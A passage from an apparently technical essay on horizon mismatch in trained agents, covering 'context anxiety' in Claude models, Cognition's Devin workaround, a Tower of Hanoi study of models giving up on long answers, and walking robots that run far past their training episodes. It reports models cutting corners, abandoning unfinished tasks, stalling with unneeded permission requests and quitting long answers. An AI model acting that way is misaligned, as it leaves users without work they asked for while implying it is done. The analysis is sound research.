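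Training with random time limits gives no guarantee beyond the longest limit in the distribution, and any practical distribution has a longest limit. Qi and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues tested only up to the longest budget used in training. If an agent succeeded at every limit from 7 to 70 turns on FrozenLake, that would be evidence that it could succeed with 50 turns, but much weaker evidence that it could with 200. When an agent starts with 200 turns, its prompt contains a number that never appeared in its training prompts, and later it has to act with a longer history than it ever had in training. A clamped clock, which shows "70 turns left" until only 70 turns remain, would fix the unfamiliar number but not the long history.

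Hiding the time limit from the policy prevents it from receiving an unfamiliar limit as input. However, the policy must still handle a long history, and it may still have some incentive for end-of-episode behaviour near the longest training limit.

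## Deployed systems that stop early or keep going

Companies that build products on another firm's language model rarely know its training limits, so they see only behaviour that a horizon mismatch might have caused. The best-documented example of such behaviour is *context anxiety*, in which a model rushes or abandons its work as if it were running out of space in its context window. The name comes from engineers working with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025.

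### Claude Sonnet 4.5 near its limit

Anthropic's *Context windows* defines a model's *context window* as all the text the model can refer to while it writes a response, including the response itself. Sonnet 4.5's standard window holds 200,000 tokens. As an agent works, its window fills with instructions, files, tool results and the agent's own writing. A full window acts as a timeout unless the software around the model frees up space.

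Cognition sells Devin, an agent that writes software. In *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5*, Marcu (2025) reports that Sonnet 4.5 raised Devin's score on the company's end-to-end tests by 12%, but behaved so differently from earlier models that Cognition had to rethink Devin's design. In the *Fortune* article *‘I think you’re testing me’*, Nolan (2025) reports that as Sonnet 4.5 approached its token limit, it began to summarise its work and make quicker decisions. Sometimes it cut corners or left tasks unfinished when it still had plenty of tokens left. Cognition also found that the model "consistently underestimates how many tokens it has left", and that its wrong estimates were very precise.

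Cognition worked around the problem by switching on a trial mode with a window of 1 million tokens but letting Devin use only 200,000 of them. The model then behaved normally.

This probably worked by changing a clock. Anthropic's servers tell Sonnet 4.5 the size of its window at the start of a task, and after each tool call they add a count of the tokens used and the tokens left. If the count followed the larger window, an agent that had used 190,000 tokens would have seen 810,000 remaining instead of 10,000. In the Last Moment problem, a clock stuck at "10 remaining" had the same effect, because the policy never received its cue to jump. The trick is safe only if other software deals with the real limit, since the model gets no warning of it. (It remains unclear why a model that receives regular counts would underestimate what it has left.)

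### Summaries and fresh starts

Anthropic's engineers saw the same behaviour when they had Sonnet 4.5 build whole applications. They tried *compaction*, which replaces the earlier part of the history with a summary and lets the same agent continue, but Anthropic reports that this wasn't enough. A *context reset* worked. In a reset, the software clears the context window and starts a new agent with a written handover of the current state and the next steps.

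The reset resembles the rounds of reasoning that Wu and colleagues used to keep a model within its trained length. But a coding agent's restart is less complete because its files persist. If the first agent leaves a feature half built, the second has to learn that from the handover or the code. Resets also use extra tokens and time.

Compaction's failure is surprising because summarising the history frees space, so an accurate count should have shown the agent more room afterwards. Anthropic's explanation is that compaction doesn't give the agent a clean slate. The summary may be a cue, since its presence shows that the window has already filled once.

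An easier remedy is to tell the model what will happen at the limit. Anthropic's guide to its Claude 4 models suggests a prompt explaining that the software will compact the history automatically, so the agent has no reason to stop early. Like partial-episode bootstrapping, the prompt distinguishes reaching the limit from ending the task, but it does so after training.

The next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, mostly didn't need these remedies. Anthropic first reported that Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the behaviour, which allowed the engineers to drop the resets and run one continuous session with compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* later described the behaviour as "gone" and the resets as unnecessary. Neither post gives a rate for either model, so a little of the behaviour may have remained.

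The posts also don't show why the behaviour went away. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Opus 4.5 doesn't receive the running token count that Sonnet 4.5 does. Better training or the missing token count may have removed the behaviour.

### Reports on later models

Similar behaviour has appeared in newer models, though apparently less often. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* describes rare cases in very long sessions where the model suggests a new session, offers to hand over, or trims its own work. This happens most often when the surrounding software shows the model a countdown of remaining tokens. The guide recommends hiding the countdown or, failing that, telling the model that it has plenty of room left.

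Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes announces its next step instead of taking it, or asks permission for something the user has already requested. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* recommends a prompt to prevent this, which includes an instruction not to stop because the session is long. That instruction is weak evidence of context anxiety, because most of the prompt deals with unnecessary questions and promises, and an agent can end its turn early for many reasons. The "early stopping in long agent prompts" that Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists for Claude Haiku 5.5 is also weak evidence.

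Long unattended runs have become more practical. In Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier* (2026), Cognition's head of research, who had tested nearly every earlier Claude model in Devin, calls Fable 5 the first he would trust to run overnight.

Anthropic now also offers a countdown as a deliberate setting, described in *Task budgets*, which gives a model a token budget for a whole task and updates the figure as it works. The aim is for the agent to report its findings before the budget runs out instead of being cut off halfway through an action. Wrapping up near a limit is the right behaviour if the limit is real. Fable 5 supports this setting, although its guide recommends hiding countdowns where possible.

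### Giving up on long answers

An agent can stop too early because it underestimates the tokens it has left, as Cognition observed, or because it overestimates the tokens its work still needs. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) looked for such overestimates in single answers to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, and the models had to write out every move.

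Six models each attempted 270 puzzles with 2 to 12 disks, and other language models checked their reasoning for complaints that the answer would be too long to write. Such complaints appeared in 73.4% of failed attempts by Claude Sonnet 3.7, 66.3% by DeepSeek R1 and 10.7% by Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 is the model that made context anxiety widely known, but it rarely showed it here. Sonnet 3.7 showed it most often even though it gets no token count, so a model can give up on a long answer without seeing one.

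When the models had complained about length, they later overestimated the length of their answers by about 24%; otherwise they underestimated it by 19%. Their accuracy was also about 15 percentage points lower when they complained, after adjusting for the model and the number of disks. These are correlations, and the models gave their estimates only after answering, so the results don't show that a wrong forecast made them give up.

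Some of the complaints were also correct. Igbinedion and colleagues estimate that Claude models need about 25 tokens per move, so a 12-disk solution of 4,095 moves takes about 102,000 tokens, but the experiment capped their answers at 64,000. The published results still list 2% accuracy for Sonnet 4.5 at 12 disks, which is hard to reconcile with that cap or with a sample of 30 puzzles. For the other models, the solution takes about 53,000 tokens, which left DeepSeek R1 little room for reasoning under its cap of 60,000.

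Further training reduced the behaviour. Igbinedion and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on correct reasoning that contained no complaints about length. On puzzles with 7 disks, a number left out of the fine-tuning data, the measured rate of complaints fell from 0.63 to 0.34. Accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, or one more puzzle out of 30. With 5 disks, the fine-tuned model solved 83.3% of the puzzles, compared with 46.7% for a version fine-tuned on all correct reasoning, so leaving out the complaints seems to have helped. Giving up is therefore partly a habit that training can change, but the experiment doesn't show how the original models acquired it.

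### Explanations for context anxiety

A horizon mismatch could produce the behaviour seen in Devin. Suppose that Sonnet 4.5's training episodes ended when the context window was full, and that unfinished work earned no reward. An agent with 10,000 tokens left would then do best to submit whatever it had. If the deployed software compacts the history and lets the task continue, an agent that still does this would stop too early, because reaching the limit no longer ends the episode. But nobody has published evidence that Sonnet 4.5's training budgets caused its behaviour, and there are at least three other explanations.

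A model that has read a lot of human writing about deadlines may hurry simply because it sees the displayed token count shrink, whatever limits it had in reinforcement learning. Cognition's workaround and the reports on Fable 5 both suggest that the count plays a role.

The model may instead have learned to summarise. Kellogg (2025), in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, guesses that Anthropic trained the model on the way Claude Code, its coding agent, works. Claude Code compacts its history when the window fills, so a model trained this way might summarise at times that suit Claude Code but not Devin. Kellogg is a commentator outside the company, but the guess fits the note-taking that Cognition saw near the end of the window.

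Models also perform worse as their histories grow longer. Chroma, a database company, found that the performance of 18 language models varied with input length, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that accuracy and recall decline as the context window fills. An agent that has lost track of its remaining tasks may declare the job done. But this decline can't easily explain why Cognition's workaround succeeded, because Devin could still fill the same 200,000 tokens and the workaround changed only how far away the limit appeared to be.

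Controlled experiments could separate these explanations. They should start every run from the same saved, half-finished tasks and change one thing at a time:

| Change | Explanation tested | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Show a false token count, or none | Reaction to the count | The agent wraps up when the displayed number is low, and keeps working if it sees none |
| Add irrelevant text but keep the displayed count the same | Decline in long contexts | The agent makes more mistakes and stops earlier |
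| Retrain without examples of summarising | Learned summarising | The premature summaries disappear |
| Train one copy in episodes that end at a full window, and another in episodes that continue after compaction | Horizon mismatch | Only the first copy wraps up early when the task can continue |

Outsiders could run the first two experiments, but the last two need access to training. A positive result in the first experiment wouldn't rule out a horizon mismatch, because the model may have learned in training to react to the count. The fourth experiment would settle that question.

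### Robots that keep walking

Walking robots are the clearest case of deployed policies that run far longer than their training episodes. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin and colleagues trained thousands of simulated four-legged robots at once, then ran the policy on a real one. Their published code limits episodes to 20 seconds by default, and they use partial-episode bootstrapping at the timeouts.

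A year later, *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, by Miki and colleagues, described a robot's hour-long hike in the Alps, on which it kept to the time recommended for human hikers. An hour is as long as 180 episodes of 20 seconds, but the ratio is only a rough guide because this was a different policy with its own training.

A robot is much more likely to fall during an hour-long run than during a 20-second training episode, even if its risk of falling stays constant. If it has a 1% chance of falling in any 20-second stretch, it will get through 99% of training episodes without a fall, but only $0.99^{180}$, or 16%, of hour-long runs. With a 0.1% chance per stretch, it will get through 84% of hour-long runs. A policy can therefore look almost perfect in training and still be unreliable when deployed, even if what it learned doesn't depend on the training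 horizon.

Several features of steady walking make long runs easier. Walking is a repeating cycle, as hopping was for Hopper, so late states look much like early ones. The policy's inputs, such as joint angles, body speed and the shape of the nearby ground, don't grow with time. The swimming robot that Wan and colleagues studied had trouble because one of its inputs did. Miki and colleagues' policy also has a memory, which could drift during a long run, but evidently it stayed usable for an hour.

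A walking policy also earns reward at every time step for following a commanded speed and direction, so it doesn't have to reach a final result before the time limit. If training treats the timeout as an interruption, the best action in a given state does not depend on how much time is left.

A walking policy also can't end its own run, because it only outputs joint targets and someone else chooses when to stop. A coding agent can stop itself, and it has to determine when to do so from a growing record of its own work. A similar difficulty arises for robots whose task has a finish, such as the simulated household robots in Karnik's thesis.

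The field runs don't include a policy trained the same way without bootstrapping, so they can't show how much the handling of timeouts contributed. Longer runs also bring gradual changes that barely occur in a 20-second episode, such as hot motors, a draining battery and worn feet. A policy trained on robots with varied weights and ground friction may tolerate some of these changes, though it would do so without having trained on long runs.
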